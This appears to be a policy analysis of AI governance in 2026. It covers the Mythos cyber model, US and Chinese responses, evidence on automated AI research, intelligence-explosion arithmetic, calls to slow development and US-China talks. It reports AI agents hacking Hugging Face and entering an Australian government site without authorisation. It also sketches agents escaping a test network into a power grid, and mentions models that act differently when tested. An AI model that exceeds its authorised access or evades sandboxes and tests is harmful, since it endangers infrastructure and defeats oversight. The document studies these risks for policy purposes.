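The American system of review was still officially voluntary. But after June, developers knew that the government could shut down a product on a Friday evening without passing a law, and that cooperation had helped Anthropic get its products back.

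### Beijing, Singapore and London

Chinese officials disagreed about how much Mythos mattered. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told ChinaTalk in May that he was hearing different accounts from people who dealt with different parts of the bureaucracy. Some officials apparently saw Mythos as another familiar kind of cyber problem, while others seemed shaken and wanted to talk about it.

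AI safety was already rising on Beijing's agenda before April. A 2025 government framework gave more space to misuse and loss of control than the 2024 version had, and a new working group under the head of Shanghai AI Lab was writing technical standards. But people involved told Sheehan in September 2025 that the government had not decided what it thought about these dangers, and officials were still making up their minds when they learned of Mythos.

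In public, Beijing was cautious. When a reporter asked on 7 May about plans for official AI talks at the coming summit between Trump and Xi, the foreign ministry said it had no information. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, by a participant in unofficial exchanges between the two countries, says some Chinese experts were suspicious of American motives. They asked why the United States, if it was truly worried about frontier AI, kept racing ahead without first governing it at home. Some thought it tended to seek negotiations when its lead was small and apply pressure when its lead was large. The June ban on all foreigners is unlikely to have eased their suspicions.

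China nevertheless had practical reasons for concern. Chinese users benefit when someone fixes Linux, but Anthropic's 11 partners, all based in the United States, had no obvious reason to look for flaws in software that only Chinese organisations use. ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, imagined a Chinese laboratory producing its own Mythos nine months later, after other countries had fixed their systems and China had the most flaws left for criminals to exploit. China might also be slow to recognise such a model. Sheehan says Chinese laboratories test far less for frontier risks than American ones, partly because they are busy complying with other regulations.

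Singapore focused on cyber defence. Its Cyber Security Agency sent formal notices to all operators of critical information infrastructure, asking boards and senior managers to reassess their security against AI-driven attacks. Britain tested the model and gave organisations ordinary security advice, such as installing updates, restricting access and keeping good logs.

### Escalation and restraint in the same measures

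Repairing software is neither escalation nor restraint, but most of the American measures were both.

| Measure in 2026 | As restraint | As escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Review before release, 2 June | A dangerous model can wait up to 30 days | The government can study its uses in attack before anyone else |
| National security memorandum, 5 June | People must be able to control the systems | Military and intelligence agencies adopt AI faster |
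| Ban on foreign nationals, 12 June | In practice it withdrew two powerful models from everyone | It was meant to deny them to foreigners, including allies |
| Partial release of Mythos 5, 26 June | Only approved organisations get the model | All of them are American |
| Limited preview of GPT-5.6, June | General release comes later | The government decides who gets an early advantage |

The ban's purpose comes closest to pure escalation. techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* describes American concern that military intelligence services in China, Russia and elsewhere could misuse advanced models. The ban looks like restraint only because Anthropic could not sort its users quickly enough.

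These measures controlled who could use a model and when, but did not limit the training of more capable models. Such controls can keep a hacking tool from criminals for a few months, but they give a rival government no reason to think that the United States has slowed down. A Chinese planner could reasonably conclude from them that the US government now regarded frontier models as strategic assets, and could want China to have such models too.

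### Why a hacking tool persuaded officials

To accept a warning about AGI, an official has to believe a forecast. Anthropic could show specific flaws in programs that governments use, and the developers had confirmed the published examples by fixing them. The British tests then added numbers from a body with no product to sell. Officials who had lacked "visceral belief", as one of Pruet and colleagues' interviewees put it, could now ask for a demonstration.

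The danger was also close. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated that Chinese developers were six to twelve months behind Mythos, so ministers could not leave the problem to their successors, as they might with one expected in 2040.

Officials also knew how to respond to software flaws, because governments already have agencies that handle them. A government can order a bank to update its computers without a theory of superintelligence. No comparable agency exists for preventing a loss of control over AI, so an official who believed warnings about this would have had no agency to pass them to.

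The threat to a government's own country is harder to assess. Sheehan suggested that China worries less than the United States about terrorists using AI, because it feels less besieged by foreign groups. Gewirtz and Schneider rejected this, pointing to the Communist Party's extreme fear of hostile forces. Sheehan replied that the party mainly fears the United States. If he is right, Washington may see a model as a danger to both countries because criminals could use it, while Beijing may see the same model as an American weapon. Only Washington's view would lead naturally to cooperation.

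Mythos changed American beliefs about how dangerous AI was, whereas DeepSeek-R1 had mainly changed beliefs about who was ahead. Because an American company had built Mythos, officials could admit the danger without admitting that the United States was losing. That probably made caution easier, though the fear of losing quickly returned, as the fight over the 90-day review shows.

### Whether publicity or the summit explains the timing

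Anthropic had commercial reasons to make Mythos sound frightening. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and calling a product too powerful to release is good advertising. On the first day, the software developer Willison (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* that the restriction sounded necessary, but his approval is weak evidence because he was relying mostly on the company's own claims.

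But publicity alone cannot have moved governments, because AI companies had been issuing well-publicized warnings about AGI for years with little result. The Trump administration was also in a bitter dispute with Anthropic and had a strong motive to dismiss its claims. The British tests found a real jump in ability, and GPT-5.5 showed that Anthropic had not invented it for marketing. Publicity may still explain why officials talked about Mythos rather than GPT-5.5 or the general trend.

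The summit planned for Beijing in May better explains some of the timing. On 24 April a US Treasury official said that AI would be on the agenda, and governments preparing for a summit look for subjects on which they can announce progress. Without that meeting, the two countries might have taken much longer to discuss AI. But the summit cannot explain why the Americans chose this subject, after more than a year in which AI negotiations had been mostly about chips. Sheehan had the impression that the American side was pushing it.

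The summit doesn't explain the vetting of models at home either. Trump signed the order more than two weeks after the meeting began, and nothing in it depends on China's agreement. He had cancelled Biden's AI order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and the Congressional Research Service finds that some tasks in the June 2026 order resemble tasks in the one he cancelled. Mythos is the most obvious explanation for this partial reversal. Singapore also warned its infrastructure operators, though it had no summit to prepare for.

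## Automated AI research and the calls to slow down in 2026

In June 2026, two months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic published figures on how much of its research AI was doing. It warned that AI systems might eventually design their successors without human help. Officials had believed the warnings about Mythos partly because software developers could confirm the flaws it found. Claims about automated AI research are harder to check because the work happens inside the companies, and most of the evidence comes from their own records.

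### What the companies report

The best-known figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that the company's AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code regardless of their value.

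In March Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

Controlled tasks show more clearly what the models can do. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

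In another experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of this gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent after 800 hours of combined work, at a computing cost of about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

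Anthropic's researchers are still better than Claude at choosing what to work on. The company tested Claude's judgement on 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Mythos Preview proposed a better next step than the researcher did in 64 per cent of cases, up from 51 per cent for the best model five months earlier. These results do not show that Claude has better judgement in general, because Anthropic picked moments at which the human had done badly and had another copy of Claude decide which next step was better.

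In September Anthropic added a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. Anthropic describes AI as "leading" at AL4, where it can do most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI R&D in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

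Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks in its July work records, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude studied how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. If the models overrate their own contribution, the index is too high. The scale may also exaggerate the speed of change. If many tasks were just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all to AL4 at once.

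About 30,000 agents were running on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. Software checked every action before it ran and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 over the month. A second system flagged about 100,000 records of the agents' work each week, and people saw about 50 of them.

OpenAI describes how hard a task its system can do, while Anthropic estimates how much of its work Claude leads, so the two companies can't be compared directly. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Like Anthropic's estimate, this is the company's own measurement. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that more than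 half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks OpenAI's agents completed successfully still needed a person to step in.

### Whether AI research has sped up

AI can do much more of the research work without making progress much faster. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, five of human work and five of waiting for experiments to run on scarce chips. If AI makes people four times as productive, the project takes 6.25 weeks, which is only 1.6 times as fast, and no further gain in their productivity could bring it below five weeks.

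Anthropic did not find that AI had doubled its pace of progress, and estimated that doubling it would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, disputes this estimate in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. It guesses that making human work five times as fast would be enough to double progress. If that guess and the staff's estimate of a fourfold productivity gain are both right, Anthropic was already close to doubling its pace, but Redwood evidently doubts the staff's estimate.

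Outside measurements don't settle the matter. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. This acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. R&D automation is unlikely to have caused it, because Anthropic didn't launch its coding agent until ten months after it began.

Anthropic calculated its own trend, which became steeper with Mythos Preview. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that the trend became either 1.86 or 4.28 times as steep, depending on which earlier model marks the change. The larger figure depends heavily on one new model. According to the Washington think tank IFP, Epoch's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August.

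Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none of the six models Epoch tested in November on real tasks from its own work met the standard it sets for employees. The six included Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which led Epoch's index.

Automation may still be having a large effect. Research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, so companies might need more and more automated work just to maintain the present pace. IFP thinks even full automation might only maintain that pace.

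### The argument for an intelligence explosion

Chan and colleagues argue that AI progress could accelerate sharply once AI does all of the research. Chan's co-authors include academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and people from OpenAI and Anthropic.

They describe a feedback loop in which better software lets a company run more automated researchers, or more capable ones, on the same chips, and those researchers then improve the software again. New chips take years to design and manufacture, but a company can start using new software almost immediately.

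OpenAI can generate roughly 10 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes, each day. If a researcher's daily work takes 500,000 tokens, that is enough for 20 million automated researchers. Chan and colleagues allow that this estimate could be about ten times too high or too low, and they assume that expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as today's.

Whether the loop accelerates depends on the *returns to research effort*, written *r*. Roughly speaking, if research effort doubles, software quality eventually doubles *r* times. Under full automation, better software also enlarges the workforce in proportion, so:

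- if *r* is below 1, each improvement leads to a smaller one and progress slows down;
- if *r* is exactly 1, the growing workforce just makes up for the growing difficulty and the pace stays the same;
- if *r* is above 1, progress speeds up for as long as *r* stays there.

The underlying formula is

growth rate of software quality = *c* × *A*^(*λ* − *β*)

Here *A* is software quality and *c* is a constant. The exponent *λ* measures how much additional researchers contribute, *β* measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and *r* is *λ*/*β*. Chan and colleagues use average estimates of 1.40 for *λ* and 1.01 for *β*, so *r* is about 1.4. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76 per cent as long as the previous one. They assume that the next doubling takes 4.5 months, which is how long software improvements currently take to double training efficiency.

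Months needed for each successive doubling:

| *r* | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (*λ* = 0.7, *β* = 1) | 4.5 | 5.5 | 6.8 | 8.4 | 10.3 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 1.4 (average estimate) | 4.5 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

Under the average estimate, progress becomes ten times as fast after about nine doublings, or 17 months. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

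The estimates of *r* come from Ho and Whitfill's study of three subfields of AI research. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90 per cent intervals are wide: 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three intervals include values below 1, at which there would be no explosion.

Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who published in each field, during years when companies were also buying far more chips. Some of the apparent improvement in software may come from the extra computing power, which would make the true *r* lower than estimated. Most estimates also ignore improvements made to a model after its main training, and including them could make *r* higher.

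Small changes in these numbers make a large difference. At the average estimate of *λ* − *β*, 0.39, software has to become more than 300 times as good before progress is ten times as fast. If *λ* − *β* were 0.1, software would have to become ten billion times as good, which would take about five years. It might run into physical limits long before that, and Chan and colleagues accept that *r* must eventually fall below 1.

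Other things could hold research back even if *r* is high:

- **Chips.** Researchers test ideas by running experiments. If these need proportionally more computing power as the largest models grow, the limited data suggest that software alone cannot produce an explosion.
- **Data.** After 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current pace. Models can learn by trial and error in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, but this is slower and more expensive in biology.
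- **Tasks that resist automation.** If people still have to do a few essential jobs, those jobs may set the pace for everything else.
- **Time.** A large training run can take three months or more. Companies can keep improving an existing model instead, but nobody knows how far that will take them.

Chan and colleagues think the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion but are probably approaching it.

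### What a six-month lead would be worth

Hendrycks and colleagues' claim that a six-month lead could equal five years of progress is simple arithmetic. Suppose a laboratory in country A is six months ahead of one in country B on 1 January and starts working at ten times today's pace that day, while B's laboratory does so on 1 July. The table measures each laboratory's progress in years at today's pace, counting from B's position on 1 January.

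| Date | A | B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 July | 5.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Next 1 January | 10.5 | 5.5 | 5 |

B is never more than six months behind A on the calendar, but six months now bring as much progress as five years did before. The example assumes that the faster pace starts suddenly and continues, that B reaches it too, and that B learns nothing from A. If B never sped up, A's lead would grow by another nine years' worth of progress every year.

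The assumption that nothing leaks is the least realistic. Suppose instead that B can copy every advance after a fixed delay:

| B's delay in copying | A's lead at today's pace | A's lead at ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 3 years 4 months |
| 1 month | 1 month | 10 months |
| 1 week | 1 week | 10 weeks |

A four-month delay is realistic today, since Chan and colleagues cite a finding from May 2026 that open models trailed the best closed ones by that much. If progress were ten times faster, B would have to copy each advance in about 12 days to keep the gap from growing. A could therefore gain a large lead even if Arbel and Tokson are right that AI knowledge leaks quickly.

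The delay might get shorter or longer. A spy could pass on a finished model very quickly, and B's own AI systems might reproduce a method faster than human researchers could. But A might keep its best systems for its own research, which would leave B no public version to learn from. B would also need enough chips to run any model it stole.

A five-year lead in AI software may not produce a five-year lead in weapons, because armies also need factories and supply chains. Chan and colleagues note that even superhuman AI might have to wait for scientific experiments. But a government that assumed a rival's software lead would carry over fully to weapons might consider a preventive attack.

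### The calls to slow down

Fortune (2026) described Anthropic's June publication as a call for an industry-wide pause. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They were requesting the means to slow down later, not an immediate slowdown.

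The signatories claimed that full automation of AI R&D was close, that it would be dangerous, and that having the option to pace it would help. IFP found that they gave no specific justification for these claims. It judged the evidence of rapid progress towards automation fairly good, and the other two claims plausible but hard to measure.

IFP also tried to define "pacing". Under its proposal, the government would identify the kinds of automated research likely to cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. Once research crossed a threshold, companies would have incentives to move chips and staff to safety work or to practical uses of existing AI. Even then, AI might improve much faster than it does now. IFP also recommends tighter chip controls to extend the American lead and give the United States more time to deal with the risks.

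That July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, which made losing control of AI seem less hypothetical. Amodei cited the hack and AI's growing ability to build its successors in an essay on 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (Boak, 2026) reports that Amodei feared a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

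Amodei wanted independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among the leading developers, and international cooperation, but he did not propose stopping AI development. Anthropic promised to admit evaluators regardless of what its competitors did.

Elon Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said they agreed. Altman wrote that no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness, and that the companies would need their government's help with international coordination. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI had already paused some of its training after the hack. On 23 September, Altman and Amodei took their warnings to the UN Security Council, the Associated Press reported.

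David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science and technology advisers, told the companies to go ahead and slow down. WVIA's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) quotes him telling them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He also said they had a selfish motive, because they could face huge liability claims if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

Sacks has a point, since a company that fears its next model can decline to build it. But a company that slows down alone may lose to a less careful one, as in the race models, so its leaders can sincerely want a slowdown and still refuse to go first. The step that Anthropic promised to take alone would let outsiders watch its progress but would not slow it.

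### Washington's answer

Trump rejected the idea within two days. In a post quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026), he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He claimed only China was happy about the campaign against AI and data centres. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the United States would lose the race to China if Congress rushed to regulate AI. He wanted the companies to take the lead in making AI safer.

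Both men cited China, but Trump also denied that the danger existed. Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reports that he dismissed it as a "hoax" in a call to Nvidia's chief executive. Someone who believes that has no reason to slow down even if China does. Trump also had economic reasons to oppose a slowdown, because share prices fell that Monday at the prospect of a slower AI build-out. The coming midterm elections should have pushed him towards slowing down, since many voters opposed new data centres and worried about losing their jobs to AI.

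On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to Associated Press and Forbes reports. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. These provisions may help a company notice that it is taking too many risks, but they do not limit how fast it can develop AI.

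Five days later Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new Super Intelligence Force, Gizmodo reported. Clayton could use the post to look for dangers in American AI laboratories or to help them beat China, and it is unclear from the appointment alone which Trump wanted.

Trump's language changed more clearly in November. On 19 November, at a summit of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, he opposed "globalist regulation" of AI in any form but also said that AI had "some bad elements" that required careful management, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. The next day, at the White House, he said that AI might be "too super" and that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not explain what these would be or when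 the two countries would negotiate them.

At the same press conference, Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad and that he wanted China to get only older chips. He discussed restraint and competition within minutes of each other.

Trump never told reporters that the automation figures had changed his mind. He had recently replaced the White House cyber director because of a growing number of technology outages in the United States, and the outages may have worried him more than forecasts about automated research. He had also just met Xi, with whom he had agreed in September to set up an AI safety channel, and needed something to announce from a trip with few concrete results.

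### Beijing's answer

Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei also asked Washington in his essay to stop selling China powerful chips and chip-making equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres. Aschenbrenner argued that a longer American lead could allow more time for safety work, but to Beijing these requests look like a plan for both countries to slow down while China stays behind.

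On 14 September, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. Global Times called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook", according to NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*.

Neither denied that AI could be dangerous. Global Times argued that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI. China's cyberspace regulator had updated its AI safety framework, which warns of more sophisticated cyberattacks and calls for monitoring whether AI could advance beyond human control. Chinese officials could therefore agree with much of what Amodei said about the risks while suspecting his motives.

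Chinese experts were still rejecting a slowdown in December. Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, reports that the computer scientist Gao Wen told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December that "development is paramount". Gao argued that rules should make AI systems trustworthy rather than hold the technology back. He sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy, so his view is influential, but he does not decide policy.

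Beijing's response to Amodei is weak evidence of how it would treat an official American offer. Beijing was answering a private company that wanted China to have fewer chips, and Trump had called the danger a hoax. He has not offered to slow American development if China does the same, so Chinese leaders have not had to decide whether to accept such an offer.

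## The US–China talks on AI, 2023 to 2026

The American and Chinese governments first agreed to hold talks on AI in 2023, under President Biden. They met once, let the talks lapse, and returned to the subject in 2026 under Trump. After each meeting the two governments issued separate summaries, known as *readouts*, so outsiders have to compare them to find out what the governments agreed on.

### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

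Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. According to the American readout, they saw a need for government talks to address the risks of advanced AI. They also restored military contacts, which China had cut in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan.

The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry. The two delegations issued no joint statement and set no date for another meeting. When Jake Sullivan visited Beijing that August, the Chinese government said that a second round would follow at a suitable time, but it did not take place under Biden.

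Neither government has explained why the talks went no further, but they had come to Geneva to discuss different problems. American officials wanted to talk about technical risks and had said beforehand that they would not negotiate over their technology controls. Beijing saw those controls as a large part of the problem. The Americans sent technology specialists from the White House and the State Department, while a diplomat responsible for relations with North America led the Chinese team. On the day of the meeting, Biden also announced higher tariffs on Chinese electric cars and chips. The disagreement predated the tariffs, but they gave Beijing little reason to make concessions.

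Biden and Xi made more progress on a narrower question. In Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the commitment in nearly the same words. Neither had to give up much, because the United States had already made the same promise with Britain and France in 2022, and China had no known plans to let AI make the decision. Both countries can still use AI in the systems that warn a president of incoming missiles, where a mistake could lead a human to make the wrong decision.

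The talks stopped when Trump returned to office in January 2025. His officials were dismissive of AI safety, and the following month the United States refused to sign the declaration of an international AI summit in Paris, although China signed it. China still named AI as a promising field for cooperation in its official summary of Trump and Xi's meeting in South Korea that October.

### Beijing, May 2026

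Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, five weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists an order for 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases, and new boards for trade and investment, but nothing on AI. Four days after Trump left, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said in response to a question that the two presidents had agreed their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

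The Chinese account may have been accurate despite the American omission, since the White House confirmed a dialogue in September. The administration may have thought the agreement too vague to announce, or may not have wanted to publicize it while Trump's allies were fighting the plan to review new models. The governments had still released few details in July, according to Chow (2026) in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that they had signed nothing on AI by mid-September.

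### Washington, September 2026

Xi's state visit of 23 to 25 September produced the first AI commitments since Lima to appear in both governments' accounts. Hürriyet Daily News's *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that economic officials prepared them in New York the weekend before, when they discussed how to share information about AI risks and give early warning of threats. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American text, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese one.

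| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | The two countries "established" a Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of an AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | They agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | They agree to establish one for "AI incidents" |

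The commitments match closely, but the two sides disagreed over the name. The White House said that both had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Beijing did not confirm this, and Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes China's foreign ministry as saying only that it "respects the US side's wording". The name could matter later because a future American government could return to the narrower meaning of "superintelligence" and claim that a break-in by an ordinary AI agent was not an "SI incident".

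The Chinese foreign ministry added that the two armed forces would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", which meant they were still negotiating it.

In his account of the visit, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the presidents had agreed to work together to prevent the misuse of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). He also said that a fair relationship meant "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage". That principle does not appear in the White House text on AI, and it would be hard to reconcile with an American policy of staying as far ahead as possible. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

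In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had worked on the channel before Xi's visit, said he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of decisions. Experts at the Brookings Institution in Washington had discussed similar exchanges in October. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested comparing notes on how to build a *sandbox*, a closed environment that a model cannot leave, and how to test models that behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that he thought this could improve safety without imposing binding limits on either country.

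Some knowledge is safer to share than other knowledge. Better sandbox designs protect everyone, but a detailed test of hacking ability is riskier to share because the recipient could use it to train an AI to hack better.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific leaders. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, which he considered one of the main achievements of the trip. Trump announced "joint guardrails" the same day without describing them.

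The Chinese account is vaguer. Xi said that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). In this account, he called for cooperation but did not report an agreement or mention military operations. Bessent's account is compatible with what Xi said, and Beijing has neither contradicted it nor confirmed a military rule.

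Bessent himself described the rule in three ways, which AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes:

- humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes";
- AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions";
- nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

These versions would have very different effects. Suppose a general approves a day of drone strikes, and software then chooses 300 targets without asking anyone. The operation satisfies the third version, because a human was involved in launching it. It clearly breaks the first, because software made 300 military decisions alone. It breaks the second if a single strike counts as "major". Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* also raises the question of whether approving a whole operation would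 be enough or a commander would have to confirm every attack. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

Both governments published the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but only the Americans have announced Bessent's rule, which would cover much more. That same day, the two presidents and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks. The text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), contains nothing about AI, not even the sentence from Lima. This omission is only weak evidence that Washington and Beijing disagreed, because Russia would also have had to accept the sentence.

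The results of the three summits look like this:

| Subject | In both governments' accounts | Announced or hoped for by one side |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks | Agreement to hold them, with an exchange due in November | Xi wants closer coordination |
| Incident channel | Agreement to establish one | Bessent wants prompt warnings of serious incidents |
| Exchanges on testing models | None | Bessent expected them at Shenzhen |
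| Humans in military decisions | General support for human control | Bessent reports a rule for military operations |
| Joint guardrails | None | Trump says they agreed to create some |
| Limits on AI development | None | None |

Press accounts of Shenzhen mention no exchange of testing methods and do not make clear whether officials held the dialogue's November session. KJZZ reported that the trip had led mostly to agreements to keep talking.

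The last row of the table matters most for the AI race. Neither government has agreed to train smaller models, delay a model or slow automated research. Bessent said the military understanding had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead. The US government released its new rule on overseas data centres three days before the presidents met, and it took effect on the day of the meeting.

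### How an incident channel would work

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website without authorisation. Australia is an American ally and had little reason to suspect an attack, but China would have more. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in the Straits Times article *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks how the US or China could assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way if AI agents entered sensitive infrastructure.

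Suppose an American company is testing AI agents that look for security flaws in a mock network. A mistake in the settings lets the agents reach the internet, and they enter the computers that control a Chinese province's electricity grid. Chinese engineers trace the intrusion to servers in the United States, but they can't tell whether it is a crime, an accident or the first stage of a war.

With a working channel, the two governments might proceed as follows:

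1. The company discovers that its agents have escaped and tells the American government.
2. An American duty officer sends Beijing a message that says when the intrusion began, which internet addresses it comes from, and how to recognise and block the agents.
3. A Chinese duty officer confirms receipt and passes the details to the grid's engineers, who check them against their own records.
4. The company shuts the agents down, and the engineers confirm that the intrusion has stopped.
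5. The American government later sends a written account of the cause.

If the Chinese engineers noticed first, their government could ask Washington whether the intruder was American and expect an answer within a few hours.

Almost every step needs a rule that the two governments have not published. They would have to settle at least these questions:

- **What counts as an incident?** Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager quoted by The Straits Times, asks whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled break-in or a market crash would qualify.
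- **How serious must it be?** Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that this is unclear. If the threshold is too low, officials will stop reading the messages, and if it is too high, the warning may come too late.
- **Who has to report?** A Brazilian company might run an agent based on a Chinese model in an American data centre. Either government could say that the incident belonged to the other.
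- **Who sits at each end?** The NSA would understand the technical details, but it also hacks foreign networks, so Beijing might not believe its assurances.
- **What must companies disclose?** A government cannot pass on a warning that it never received.
- **Does a message admit guilt?** Officials may delay if their warning could become evidence for a demand for compensation.

Neither government is likely to report its own espionage, so the channel would have to exclude deliberate operations. But a government that had attacked on purpose could then use the channel to claim the attack was an accident.

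An example with invented numbers shows why the content of the message matters. Before any call, Beijing thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the intrusion is deliberate. It expects Washington to call 90 per cent of the time after an accident and, to cover up what it did, 60 per cent of the time after a deliberate attack. If the rules also required a call to include a way to stop the agents, an attacker would call only 5 per cent of the time, because calling would end the attack.

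| What a call must contain | Chance of a deliberate attack if Washington calls | Chance if it does not call |
|---|---|---|
| An assurance that it was an accident | 22% | 63% |
| The assurance and a way to stop the agents | 2% | 80% |

An assurance alone helps only a little, but one that would ruin an attack if it were real is very persuasive. A better channel also makes silence more suspicious. If the company hid its mistake for three days, the American government would have nothing to report, and Beijing could take the silence as a sign of guilt. The crisis might then be worse than if there were no channel. Requiring companies to quickly tell their own government about escaped agents would therefore be as important as the channel between the two governments.

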